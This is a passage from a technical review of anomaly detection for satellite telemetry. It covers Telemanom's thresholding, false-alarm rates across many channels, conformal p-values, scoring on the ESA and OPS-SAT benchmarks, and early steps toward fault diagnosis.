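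The result also depends on the future resembling the past. Alcarria and colleagues set a target of 1 percent, but their detector flagged about 2 percent of healthy time in one mission and 20 percent in the other. Some of the excess may come from merging neighbouring alarms, but they describe α as a target, not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. They recalculate the threshold every month and move it 5 percent of the way towards the new value. This prevents sudden jumps, but if normal scores doubled permanently, after a year the threshold would have moved less than half of the way to its new level.

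### Telemanom

Telemanom is the detector that researchers most often compare new spacecraft methods against. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested it on data from the soil-moisture satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity.

Each channel has its own LSTM network with two hidden layers of 80 units. The network's inputs are the channel's recent values and an encoded record of which spacecraft modules received commands. In the original tests, it predicted only one value ahead. Separate models let engineers trace an alarm to a channel, but they cannot detect a broken relation between two channels.

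Forecasts often miss the exact moment of an abrupt but healthy change, which produces a spike in the prediction error e(t). Telemanom therefore smooths the errors with an exponentially weighted average. In its usual form this is

eₛ(t) = a·e(t) + (1 − a)·eₛ(t − 1)

with a between 0 and 1. A spike of one sample shrinks to a fraction a of its height, while an error that persists comes through almost in full.

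In the experiments, telemetry arrived as one-minute values in batches of 70 minutes, to match SMAP's downlinks. Telemanom judged each batch against the previous 2,100 values, or 35 hours. It considers thresholds of the form

ε = μ(eₛ) + zσ(eₛ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors and z runs from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. It then picks the ε that gives the highest value of

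[Δμ/μ(eₛ) + Δσ/σ(eₛ)] / (|eₐ| + |E|²)

Here Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which the mean and standard deviation fall when the errors above ε are left out, |eₐ| is the number of those errors, and |E| is the number of separate runs they form. With a good threshold, therefore, only a few errors in very few runs lie above ε, but leaving them out greatly lowers the mean and standard deviation.

Suppose that 2,080 of 2,100 errors average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The rest are a burst of ten errors of 0.20 and five short blips, each with two errors of 0.06. At z = 2.5 the threshold is 0.055, which catches the burst and all the blips. These are 20 errors in six groups, so the denominator is 20 + 6² = 56 and the value is 0.012. At z = 3 the threshold is 0.062, which catches only the burst. Removing only the burst reduces the spread slightly less, but the denominator falls to 10 + 1²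 = 11 and the value rises to 0.057. Telemanom therefore chooses z = 3 over z = 2.5, flagging the burst and ignoring the blips.

The formula may flag the highest error in a quiet period, so Telemanom prunes minor peaks. It sorts the peaks of the flagged runs from highest to lowest, adds the highest unflagged error at the end, and calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next. It keeps every run whose peak comes before the last drop that meets a set minimum, and treats the rest as normal. In the paper's example, the peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072, the highest unflagged error is 0.00994, and the minimum drop is 10 percent. The first drop is 23 percent and the second is 7 percent, so the first run remains an anomaly and the second is reclassified as normal.

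The severity score of each remaining run is the height of its peak above ε, divided by μ(eₛ) + σ(eₛ). If a channel raises too many alarms, engineers can set a minimum severity for it, based on past scores or on alarms that operators have marked as false.

The threshold can miss the later part of a long fault, because the fault raises the mean and standard deviation used to set it. If the error jumps to a constant higher level and fills a share f of the history, that level is √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean. The distance falls below 2.5 standard deviations once f exceeds about 14 percent. With 35 hours of history, the alarm would therefore stop after about five hours even if the fault continued.

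Hundman and colleagues took 105 anomalies in 82 channels from incident reports. They trained each model on at least two days of data and tested it on the five days around an anomaly. They counted an alarm as correct if it overlapped any part of the period marked as anomalous. For comparison, they applied a Gaussian threshold to the same forecasts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

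| Threshold | Anomalies found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom with pruning | 84 | 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Telemanom without pruning | 89 | 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| Gaussian | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 66.7% |

Pruning removed 81 false alarms but also caused five real anomalies to be missed. The Gaussian threshold had lower recall at the same precision, and a statistical test rejected the Gaussian assumption for every set of smoothed errors. With pruning, recall was 90 percent for anomalies that stood out by their value alone and 69 percent for those that were unusual only in context. The paper reports an F0.5 of 0.71 for Telemanom with pruning, but the precision and recall in the table give 0.86.

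Hundman and colleagues warn that the precision is overstated, because they assumed one anomaly every five days and left out channels without anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues also consider the dataset too easy and its labels inconsistent. In a pilot that began in October 2017, Telemanom monitored more than 700 SMAP channels and found several confirmed anomalies. False alarms were a major obstacle to wider use, since even a couple could discourage operators from using it. Slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2020) list the spacecraft's event records as an additional input, which may help the forecasts account for planned activity.

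Kotowski and colleagues found that the published code also has a rule, barely documented in the paper, that smoothed errors below 0.05 never count as anomalous. They removed this minimum for one version and lowered it to 0.007 for another after inspecting the training errors by hand, a choice they call highly subjective. The minimum accounts for the difference between F0.5 scores of 0.178 and 0.786 in the opening table. Forecasting with a threshold remains competitive, and in 2026 it gave Goetze and colleagues better results on ESA data than two classification methods did.

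### False alarms across a thousand channels

Suppose a detector tests 1,000 channels every ten minutes, and each test of a healthy channel has a 0.001 chance of crossing the threshold. That makes 144,000 tests and 144 false alarms a day, or 1,008 false alarms a week. If one real anomaly occurs each week and the detector always finds it, precision is 1/1,009, or about 0.1 percent. To get only one false alarm per real anomaly, the chance of a false alarm on each test would have to be about one in a million.

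Tests on a few channels hide this problem. The version of Telemanom that had a precision of 0.999 on six channels had only 0.050 on all 58. The two tests contained different events, but Kotowski and colleagues see the same general pattern, in which every additional channel is another opportunity for a false detection.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive hits (scores above the threshold). It is the statistical version of the confirmation time in on-board limit checks. If errors are independent, the probability of three false hits in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The 1,000 channels would then produce one false alarm about every 19 years, and precision would be 99.9 percent. Waiting for the third hit delays the alarm by 20 minutes.

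Errors are rarely independent. Suppose instead that half of all false hits are followed by another at the next test of the same channel. The 144 daily hits then form 72 runs, a quarter of which reach three hits. That leaves 18 false alarms a day, or 126 a week, and a precision of 0.8 percent. Persistence has cut the number of runs that raise an alarm by a factor of four, whereas it would have cut alarms a millionfold if errors were independent.

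Overlapping windows are one cause of correlated errors. A window of 64 steps at 30-second intervals, like the one Alcarria and colleagues use, covers 32 minutes. Two such windows ten minutes apart share 22 minutes of data, and a single glitch can stay in the window long enough to produce three hits. Using windows that don't overlap would prevent this but delay the alarm further. It would not help with a manoeuvre that lasts for hours or ageing that has made the model out of date, because both can produce hits for as long as they continue.

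Grouping detections that are close together in time reduces the number of alarms without delaying the first one. Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart, on the advice of satellite operations centres. Operators then see one event instead of a series, but two separate faults that occur close together may also be merged.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal anomaly detection converts any anomaly score into a p-value, which engineers can compare directly with the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure. Engineers train the model on one set of healthy data and then use it to score a separate calibration set of n healthy readings. The p-value of a new reading with score s is

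p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, and for a healthy reading

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

This holds if the new reading and the calibration readings are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of being among the top 10 of 1,000 is 1 percent. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any model, even a poor one that finds few faults. However, α is not the share of alarms that are false, and with α = 0.001 the thousand channels could still produce 144 false alarms a day.

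The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while a mission typically has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that an unlucky set can make the p-values systematically too small. With 999 independent calibration scores and α = 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate for a given set has a 95 percent chance of being between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The paper offers a correction whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but it finds fewer anomalies.

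Very low false-alarm rates need very large calibration sets, because with n calibration scores, p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A rate of one in a million takes almost a million scores, which is 19 years of data for one channel at one score every ten minutes. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of p-values, but it suits searching an archive better than continuous monitoring. In a batch with no real anomaly, any alarm is false, so a 10 percent limit allows false alarms in one such batch out of ten. With a new batch every ten minutes, about 14 batches a day could contain false alarms.

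Telemetry also violates exchangeability. Readings from neighbouring minutes resemble each other, and this year's readings may differ from last year's. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much of the guarantee remains. In the form that Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use for alarms, the bound is

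P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for calibration score i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probability distribution of the whole sequence changes when the new score swaps places with score i. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 at most. Even if the second term is only 0.01, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.011, or 11 times the intended rate. The true rate may be lower, but the theory no longer promises it.

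Engineers can reduce the effect of drift by giving old scores less weight. But if the weight falls by 1 percent with each step into the past, the weights add up to at most 99, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A detector that adapts this quickly cannot be set to an alarm rate as low as one in a thousand.

Drift can make conformal intervals unreliable in practice. Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity data, standard intervals meant to contain 90 percent of values contained far fewer for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to the target. Martinez Gil and colleagues adjust the weights automatically. With one forecasting model on seven public datasets, this cut the average calibration error, the gap between target and measured false-alarm rates, from 0.038 to 0.025. The remaining error is still 25 times the rate of 0.001 in the thousand-channel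 example. Their method also adapts quickly to a lasting anomaly, which limits the number of alarms but could silence the alarm while a satellite's fault continues.

Conformal martingales combine p-values over time without requiring a fixed number of low p-values. One version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues starts at 1 and, with its parameter set to 0.5, multiplies the running total by 0.5/√p at each step. Three consecutive p-values of 0.01 multiply the total by 125, which can take it from 1 to above an alarm level of 100. If the p-values are valid at every step, the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a healthy channel is at most 1/100, however long monitoring lasts. Correlated telemetry weakens this guarantee too. The total tends to shrink while the channel is healthy, so a fault late in the mission needs more evidence to raise an alarm and takes longer to detect. Restarting the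 calculation at intervals reduces this delay. An alarm may mean only that the satellite has aged and the model needs retraining.

### Missed faults, late alarms and false alarms

Raising the threshold or requiring more consecutive hits reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more faults and finds others later. The best balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a false alarm costs F and failing to respond to a fault costs M, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds

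F / (F + M)

Suppose an operator needs half an hour to investigate an alarm, and a missed fault loses 100 hours of operation. The alarm is worth raising if the probability of a fault is above 0.5 percent. If a false alarm would automatically switch off a healthy instrument and lose 24 hours of observation, the probability must exceed 19 percent.

The calculation for the operator leaves out the loss of trust that false alarms cause. The ESA operations engineers who worked with Kotowski and colleagues put avoiding false alarms first, because they take time to resolve and discourage people from using the detector. The engineers also prefer a moderately late alarm to an early one that they cannot confirm. The benchmark's timing score, which follows a survey of engineers, normally gives 0.5 to an alarm that is late by half the anomaly's duration, but only 0.15 to one that is early by the same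 amount.

For an automatic response, M covers only the damage that would occur before operators could act. This is close to zero for bearing wear that develops over months, so there is little reason to risk switching off a healthy wheel. If the batteries are draining between contacts, it can be the loss of the whole satellite. Delay also matters more in that case. When Integral's batteries had three hours left in 2021, a 20-minute confirmation would have used up a ninth of that time.

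Engineers can also combine detectors to shift the balance between false alarms and missed faults. *Hera AI FDIR* (Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues, 2025) did this for ESA's Hera asteroid mission by requiring either agreement between two outputs or a warning from just one. A single detector can have two thresholds. Crossing the lower one adds an item to the operators' list, while crossing the higher one, subject to a persistence rule, starts a recovery action.

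## How well detectors do on real telemetry

The same detector can score 0.95 on one set of real telemetry and almost zero on another. Much of the difference comes from which events and channels a test includes and what counts as a correct alarm.

### Why older scores mislead

For years, researchers mostly tested new detectors on the data that NASA engineers published with Telemanom. It comes from the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover's mission, Mars Science Laboratory (MSL). Kotowski and colleagues found more than 200 publications that mention the two datasets.

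Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, describe four problems in popular benchmarks, including NASA's. One is that many anomalies are so obvious that a single line of code can find them, for example by flagging every jump above a set size. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series anomaly detection, reports that simple baselines beat the leading deep-learning models on both SMAP and MSL.

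Anomalies are also far too common in these data. According to *Position*, they make up 13 percent of the SMAP test readings and 10 percent of the MSL ones. In ESA's data, events of every kind make up about 1 percent. A related problem is run-to-failure bias, the tendency of anomalies to come at the end of a recording. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that a detector can then improve its score by guessing that the last readings are anomalous.

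The remaining problem is wrong labels, which make a detector's correct results count as errors. NASA's labels came from incident reports, and ESA's reports suggest how errors arise from such sources. Kotowski and colleagues found that ESA's reports usually gave only approximate times and a small fraction of the affected channels, and often left out well-known anomalies.

Researchers also cannot use the NASA data to test whether a detector flags a broken relation between channels, such as a wheel current too high for the wheel's speed. The data consist of 82 separate recordings, each with one channel and a record of commands, and the recordings are not synchronised with one another. Many researchers nevertheless treat the data as multichannel recordings.

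A popular scoring method called point adjustment made results look better still. If a detector flags one reading anywhere in an anomaly, the method counts every reading in that anomaly as found. Suppose a useless detector flags 1 percent of readings at random, and anomalies last 500 readings each and fill 10 percent of the data. Its chance of hitting any given anomaly at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

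After point adjustment, the detector's recall is 0.993 and its precision is 0.92, giving an F1 score, which weights the two equally, of 0.95. Without adjustment, F1 is 0.02. The adjusted F1 would fall to 0.67 if anomalies filled only 1 percent of the data, so the inflation is worse when a dataset contains an unrealistic number of anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues rejected point adjustment partly because it can let random scores match the best published results in some cases.

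Wu and Keogh concluded that much of the field's apparent progress may not be real. They proposed a replacement archive, but *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that the archive contains only single-channel data.

### The ESA benchmark

The ESA Anomaly Detection Benchmark (ESA-ADB) was a response to these problems. ESA released the data openly because satellite telemetry is often proprietary, inconsistent in format or unavailable. Operators chose three missions whose histories included anomalies that limit checks had trouble detecting. The benchmark is therefore deliberately hard, and its events are not a representative sample of satellite faults.

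| | Channels | Channels monitored for anomalies | Anomalies | Rare nominal events | Communication gaps | Segments with invalid values | All annotated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | 76 | 58 | 118 | 78 | 4 | 0 | 200 |
| Mission 2 | 100 | 47 | 31 | 613 | 0 | 0 | 644 |
| Mission 3 | 48 | 24 | 8 | 25 | 397 | 156 | 586 |
| Total | 224 | 129 | 157 | 716 | 401 | 156 | 1,430 |

Kotowski and colleagues left Mission 3 out of the comparisons because its data had many gaps, long stretches of constant values and only a few anomalies, all trivial to detect.

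*The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team labelled the data. The team started from ESA's anomaly reports, then ran detection algorithms over the telemetry to look for anything the reports had missed. Most of the extra findings were planned operations, but several were real anomalies, which surprised the operators. Some of these had no effect on the mission, and the team debated whether to label them. It did, because otherwise a detector would lose points for finding a real anomaly. This process may bias the labels towards events that existing algorithms can find.

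The team also limited each annotation to two weeks, because a random alarm is more likely to hit a long event. For longer anomalies, it marked only the most representative part at the beginning.

The benchmark splits Missions 1 and 2 in time, with the first half for training and the second for testing. That gives 84 months of training data for Mission 1 and 21 for Mission 2, of which the last three months are for validation. ESA multiplied each mission's timeline by an undisclosed factor greater than 1 to hide the mission's identity, so these are not calendar months. Kotowski and colleagues had to change the testing software, which by default gave unsupervised algorithms access to the test data before scoring it.

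Missions 1 and 2 have small sets of 6 and 11 channels, respectively, for simpler models. The number of events in the test half depends on the channel set.

| Test data | Anomalies | Rare nominal events |
|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | 29 | 36 |
| Mission 1, 58 channels | 55 | 36 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | 4 | 345 |
| Mission 2, 47 channels | 9 | 352 |

None of the tested algorithms can explicitly distinguish anomalies from rare nominal events, so both count as targets in the main scores. The Mission 2 score therefore depends almost entirely on rare nominal events, which operators do not want to be alerted to more than once.

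### Why the score needs a correction

ESA-ADB counts an event as found if an alarm overlaps any part of it, because one alarm is enough to start an investigation. Plain event-wise precision is TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of events found and FP is the number of separate false alarms. Under this formula, a detector that raises one alarm and never switches it off finds every event with perfect precision, because its only alarm overlaps real events and so doesn't count as false.

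Kotowski and colleagues therefore use a correction by Sehili and Zhang that multiplies precision by the share of healthy time without an alarm:

P = TP/(TP + FP) × (1 − t_F/t_N)

where t_F is the total duration of false detections and t_N is the total healthy time. The corrected precision goes into the F0.5 formula in place of the plain one.

In an invented example, a satellite has ten anomalies of one day each in 100 days, which leaves 90 healthy days.

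| Detector | Anomalies found | False alarms | Healthy time flagged | Plain F0.5 | Corrected F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm lasting all 100 days | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| One alarm lasting 50 days | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Ten short alarms | 8 | 2, one hour each | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The correction moves the only useful detector from last place under the plain score to first. It is still fairly mild, because a detector that keeps an alarm on for a fifth of all healthy time loses only a fifth of its precision.

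### What the baselines achieved

Kotowski and colleagues tested eight algorithms, mostly with default settings, so better tuning might raise the scores. The table gives the corrected F0.5 for anomalies and rare nominal events together. "Pruned" Telemanom ignores smoothed errors below 0.007.

| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, 58 channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, 47 channels |
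|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each channel, 5 standard deviations | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Principal components | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
| Isolation forest | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.609 | 0.027 |
| Isolation forest with windows | <0.001 | Out of memory | 0.949 | 0.042 |
| DC-VAE autoencoder, 5 standard deviations | 0.075 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.011 |
| Telemanom | 0.178 | 0.008 | 0.224 | 0.064 |
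| Telemanom, pruned | 0.786 | 0.061 | 0.842 | 0.071 |

#### Mission 1, small set

Pruned Telemanom's score of 0.786 combines a precision of 0.999 with a recall of 0.424. Recall was low mostly because the detector missed nearly all the rare nominal events. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, recall was 0.862 (25 of 29) and F0.5 was 0.968. Detecting most anomalies while ignoring rare nominal events is close to what operators want, but this result depends on the hand-picked 0.007 minimum.

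The alarms' start times were inaccurate. Detection began after the marked start for only one of the 25 anomalies. A likely cause is a Telemanom setting that extends each detection by up to 100 readings in each direction (50 minutes at Mission 1's sampling interval). In live use, the software could not raise an alarm before the error that caused it, but operators would see a misleading start time.

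The isolation forests and other unsupervised methods found more than half of the events but had precision below 0.001. Noise and uneven sampling probably contributed to the low precision, as did the methods' assumption that anomalies are equally common in the training and test data.

#### Mission 1, all channels

With all 58 channels, pruned Telemanom found 87 percent of events, but its precision fell to 0.050, meaning only one alarm in 20 was real. That implies at most about 1,500 false alarms in 84 months, or 18 a month, which operators could perhaps review.

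More channels mean more opportunities for false alarms, but that explains only part of the drop. When Kotowski and colleagues combined detections from randomly chosen channels, the number of false alarms grew slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of channels. When they tested the all-channel model on just the original six channels, its F0.5 was 0.054, compared with 0.786 for the model trained on those six alone. The events and channels were the same, so the larger model must have been worse at monitoring them. This may be because a single network forecasting 58 channels makes larger errors on each, which then exceed the 0.007 minimum. If so, separate models for small groups of related channels might work better.

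#### Mission 2, small set

The isolation forest with windows scored 0.949, with a precision of 0.951 and a recall of 0.940. It beat both neural networks because nearly all the events were rare nominal ones with large, sudden changes, which a forest can isolate in a few cuts. Telemanom did worse because it cannot forecast commanded operations.

The ranking also depends on the relative weight of precision and recall. If recall has at least as much weight as precision, even the ordinary isolation forest beats pruned Telemanom. Pruned Telemanom beats the windowed forest only if recall has almost no weight.

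The high score is misleading, because neither the windowed forest nor pruned Telemanom found any of the four true anomalies in the small set. The ordinary isolation forest found all four, but with a precision of 0.004.

#### Mission 2, all channels

Every method did badly on the full set. The best was the principal components classifier, which learns how the channels usually vary together and measures how far a reading departs from that pattern. It found almost every event, but its precision was only 0.064.

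No method detected all nine true anomalies without false alarms. Both versions of Telemanom had an anomaly recall of 1.000, but only about one in a thousand of their alarms was real. The published recall values for this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the calculation covered six anomalies instead of nine. Either sample is too small to rank the methods by recall. The low precision is a clearer result because it is based on thousands of false alarms.

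A small disturbance in one group of channels can be an anomaly or a harmless operation, depending on whether a telecommand preceded it. In one case, an uncommanded anomaly came directly before a similar commanded event. Kotowski and colleagues concluded that widely used algorithms were not yet suitable for effective deployment, even after the team adapted them.

### Results since the baselines

Several later detectors have much higher scores on ESA data, but the tests differ in ways that affect the numbers.

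| Work | Test data | How it differs from the benchmark | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, pruned Telemanom | Mission 1, second half, all channels | None | 0.061 |
| Allegrini and Pompei | Mission 1, hidden contest data | Different test data | 0.853 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, from the second month on | Monthly retraining; merged alarms | 0.700 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | Mission 1, second half, all channels | No correction for long alarms | 0.781 |
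| Goetze and colleagues, forecasting | ESA-ADB data | More lenient matching of alarms to events | 0.927 |

#### The Kaggle challenge

KP Labs, which helped create the benchmark, launched a public contest with the University of Pisa on the competition site Kaggle. Contestants could see their scores on 35 percent of a hidden test set (the public part) during the contest. The other 65 percent (the private part) decided the final ranking. Allegrini and Pompei, of the University of Pisa, came first on the public part with a score of 0.931 and third on the private part with 0.853.

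Their results also show the risk of tuning to a public score. After the contest, they compared 21 versions of their method. The version that scored best on the public data, with 0.929, scored 0.853 on the private data. Another version scored 0.900 on the private data but only 0.856 on the public data, so they would have had little reason to submit it without knowing the private scores. The fair measure of their method is therefore 0.853.

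The final stage of their method combines the results from different channels. Logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, generally did this better than an LSTM. The whole calculation took about ten hours on a small desktop computer without a graphics card.

A score of 0.853 is a large improvement on 0.061, even allowing for the different test data. Much of the improvement probably comes from training on labelled events, which the baselines hardly used. But the contest also counted detections of rare nominal events as correct, so operators cannot tell from the score how many alarms would concern real faults.

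*Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a follow-up contest from KP Labs and Warsaw University of Technology. The contest addresses a different risk, that an attacker could plant hidden "trojans" in a forecasting model by tampering with its training data.

#### Detection without labels

The detector from Alcarria and colleagues uses no labels and covers all the monitored channels. It scored 0.700 on Mission 1, with a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 0.408, and 0.698 on Mission 2. They compare these scores with 0.786 and 0.949 for methods they call supervised. Those are the small-set scores of pruned Telemanom and the windowed isolation forest, and the forest uses no labels either. They also report that an existing industrial system that uses no labels scored 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2 with a fixed split.

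Their test covers nearly all of each mission instead of the second half. In Mission 1, many events fall in the first year and belong to one class. The running score was above 0.9 during that period and later settled between 0.7 and 0.8, so the easier early events probably raised the final score.

The alarms also lasted a long time, covering a fifth of healthy time on Mission 2, or about 8 of the 40 months tested. An alarm that is on so often will overlap some events by chance. Merging alarms less than six hours apart further reduces the number of false alarms but not the time they cover. Operators might find the alarms harder to use than they would expect from a score of 0.698.

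#### Supervised and unsupervised methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues tested three supervised networks and two unsupervised methods on the benchmark's time-based split. On all of Mission 1's channels, the graph attention network scored highest, at 0.781, while ECOD, one of the unsupervised methods, scored 0.065. On all of Mission 2's channels, the graph attention network scored 0.172, the lowest of the three networks. The highest score there was 0.279, from a convolutional network that looks for short patterns at several time scales.

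These scores cannot be compared directly with the ESA baselines, because their precision formula lacks the correction for long alarms. On Mission 1's small set, the attention network's precision and recall also imply an event-based accuracy of about 0.01, but the paper reports 0.90. The other two networks show a similar mismatch, while ECOD's figures nearly agree. The networks' scores may therefore count individual time windows instead of events, which would make the comparison with ECOD unfair. The graph convolutional network's results are also identical for two missions, which is probably a copying error.

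The comparison of the three supervised networks is more useful because they all seem to have been scored the same way. It doesn't support choosing one architecture for every mission.

#### The highest score

Goetze and colleagues report an F0.5 of 0.927 for a forecasting network with a threshold, the highest figure in the table. Their scoring merges events less than 60 seconds apart and allows early alarms, which makes high scores easier to get. Forecasting beat classification under these rules, but that does not show that their detector is better than the contest entry.

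The contest result is the strongest evidence of progress on Mission 1, because it uses the official metric on data that contestants could not see. There is no comparable evidence for Mission 2, where the hardest task is to find a few anomalies among hundreds of harmless operations.

### The OPS-SAT benchmark

The benchmark from Ruszczak and colleagues is much smaller and suits quick experiments, especially with models meant to run on board. It has about 300,000 readings from nine channels of the satellite, whose mission ended in May 2024, divided into fragments that average 143 readings each. Because it has fixed training and test sets and recommended metrics, its results are easier to compare than those from the varied tests on ESA-ADB.

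Each fragment in the OPS-SAT benchmark has a single label, so a detector only has to classify the whole fragment as normal or anomalous. It does not have to find when an anomaly starts or avoid repeated alarms during months of monitoring. Kotowski and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, call it a "toy dataset".

The benchmark's high share of anomalies also makes precision look better than it would be in service. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of anomalous fragments and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones. If 20 percent of fragments are anomalous, as in the benchmark, its precision is 96 percent. If only one fragment in a thousand were anomalous, its precision would be 8 percent. OPS-SAT scores are reasonable for comparing two classifiers, but they do not predict how many false alarms operators would get.

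### Early in a mission

A new satellite has little telemetry for a detector to learn from, and its behaviour may change as operators finish testing its equipment. Kotowski and colleagues simulated this by training detectors on shorter periods from the start of each mission. They always used the small set of channels and tested on the same half of the data.

| Training data | Pruned Telemanom | Isolation forest with windows |
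|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 3 months | 0.227 | <0.001 |
| Mission 1, 10 months | 0.311 | <0.001 |
| Mission 1, 21 months | 0.776 | <0.001 |
| Mission 1, 42 months | 0.776 | <0.001 |
| Mission 1, 84 months | 0.786 | <0.001 |
| Mission 2, 1 month | 0.622 | 0.020 |
| Mission 2, 5 months | 0.757 | 0.901 |
| Mission 2, 10 months | 0.731 | 0.947 |
| Mission 2, 21 months | 0.842 | 0.949 |

A reasonable detector is estimated to need at least 21 months of data for Mission 1 and 5 months for Mission 2. Mission 1's very long seasonal cycle may explain the difference, because a model trained on only part of the cycle could mistake the rest for anomalies.

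Beyond that minimum, more training data helped little and sometimes lowered scores. Telemanom without pruning scored 0.309 on Mission 1 when trained on 42 months of data, but only 0.178 when trained on 84. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that changes in the satellite's behaviour over time may be the cause.

Detectors trained on only a few months of data would probably do better in practice than in this test, because engineers would normally retrain them as the mission went on. In the test, a model trained on Mission 1's first three months had to monitor telemetry from years later. Alcarria and colleagues test the more realistic case, training each month on the previous month's data. Their detector can be used from the second month, and on Mission 2 its running score dipped briefly in the first months before settling around 0.7. Monthly retraining can therefore replace some of the missing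 history, but a model trained on one month of data has no record of last year's eclipse season or of an operation that takes place twice a year.

### From one mission to another

Operators of a new satellite would benefit most from a detector already trained on data from older satellites. ESA-ADB uses the same names for subsystems and physical units in all its missions, so researchers could train one model on several missions. But Kotowski and colleagues, Alcarria and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues tested each detector on the same mission it was trained on, so their scores do not directly measure transfer between missions.

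Indirect evidence suggests that a detector that does well on one mission may do poorly on another. The windowed isolation forest scored 0.949 on one mission's small set and less than 0.001 on the other's. Kotowski and colleagues warn that Telemanom's thresholds may not suit other missions either.

Alcarria and colleagues compared the two missions statistically and found that the average channel varied about ten times as much, relative to its mean, in Mission 2 as in Mission 1. They also measured a large distance between the missions' overall distributions, and shuffling the mission labels 200 times never produced one as large. That distance is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the anonymised channel numbers follow the order of the files. Channel 10 may be a temperature on one satellite and a voltage on the other, and the distributions would then differ even if the satellites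 behaved alike.

Engineers may be able to reuse a detector's architecture, but they should expect to retrain the model and set new thresholds for each satellite. Goetze and colleagues chose their network type in earlier work on NASA's SMAP and MSL data, then got good results with it on ESA's data under their scoring.

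## From an alarm to the faulty unit and a recovery action

An alarm shows that telemetry is unusual. To choose a response less disruptive than safe mode, operators or software must also identify the faulty unit. This is often harder than detection, because one fault can disturb many channels and different faults can disturb the same channels.

*PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for automatic recovery using language models, finds an average of 17.9 marked channels per event in ESA's Mission 1 data, counting rare nominal events and communication gaps as events. Faults spread partly for physical reasons. Abdel Aziz, Hussein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spacecraft 3-axis Controlled Attitude Determination and Control System Reaction Wheels Fault Detection* that when one reaction wheel changes speed, the others have to compensate. A fault in one wheel therefore alters the telemetry of healthy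 wheels too.

Different faults can produce the same reading, and therefore the same Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, a wheel draws 0.65 amperes at a reported speed of 1,250 rpm, which gives a distance of 9.5. The cause could be a sticking bearing, a biased current sensor, or a failed speed sensor on a healthy wheel that is really turning at 2,750 rpm, where 0.65 amperes is normal.

### Routes to a diagnosis

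The cheapest clue is each channel's share of the anomaly score. An autoencoder's score adds up squared errors, so the share of channel j is

cⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σᵢ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̂ᵢₖ)²

where i runs over the time steps and k over all channels. A high share shows where the telemetry departs most from the model's reconstruction, which may not be where the fault is. In the wheel example, speed and current each contribute exactly half of the linear autoencoder's error, so the shares give no hint as to which of them is wrong.

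Physical models can provide better clues. *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (Crotti and Colagrossi, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the satellite runs a model of its equipment alongside the real equipment and calculates the differences between them, called residuals. Engineers can work out in advance which residuals each fault should disturb, known as the fault's signature, and then look for the fault whose signature matches the observed residuals. The table gives simplified signatures for four faults. A star tracker is a camera that measures the satellite's attitude from the positions of stars.

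| Fault | Motor current and reported wheel speed | Reported wheel speed and satellite's rotation | Gyroscope and star tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
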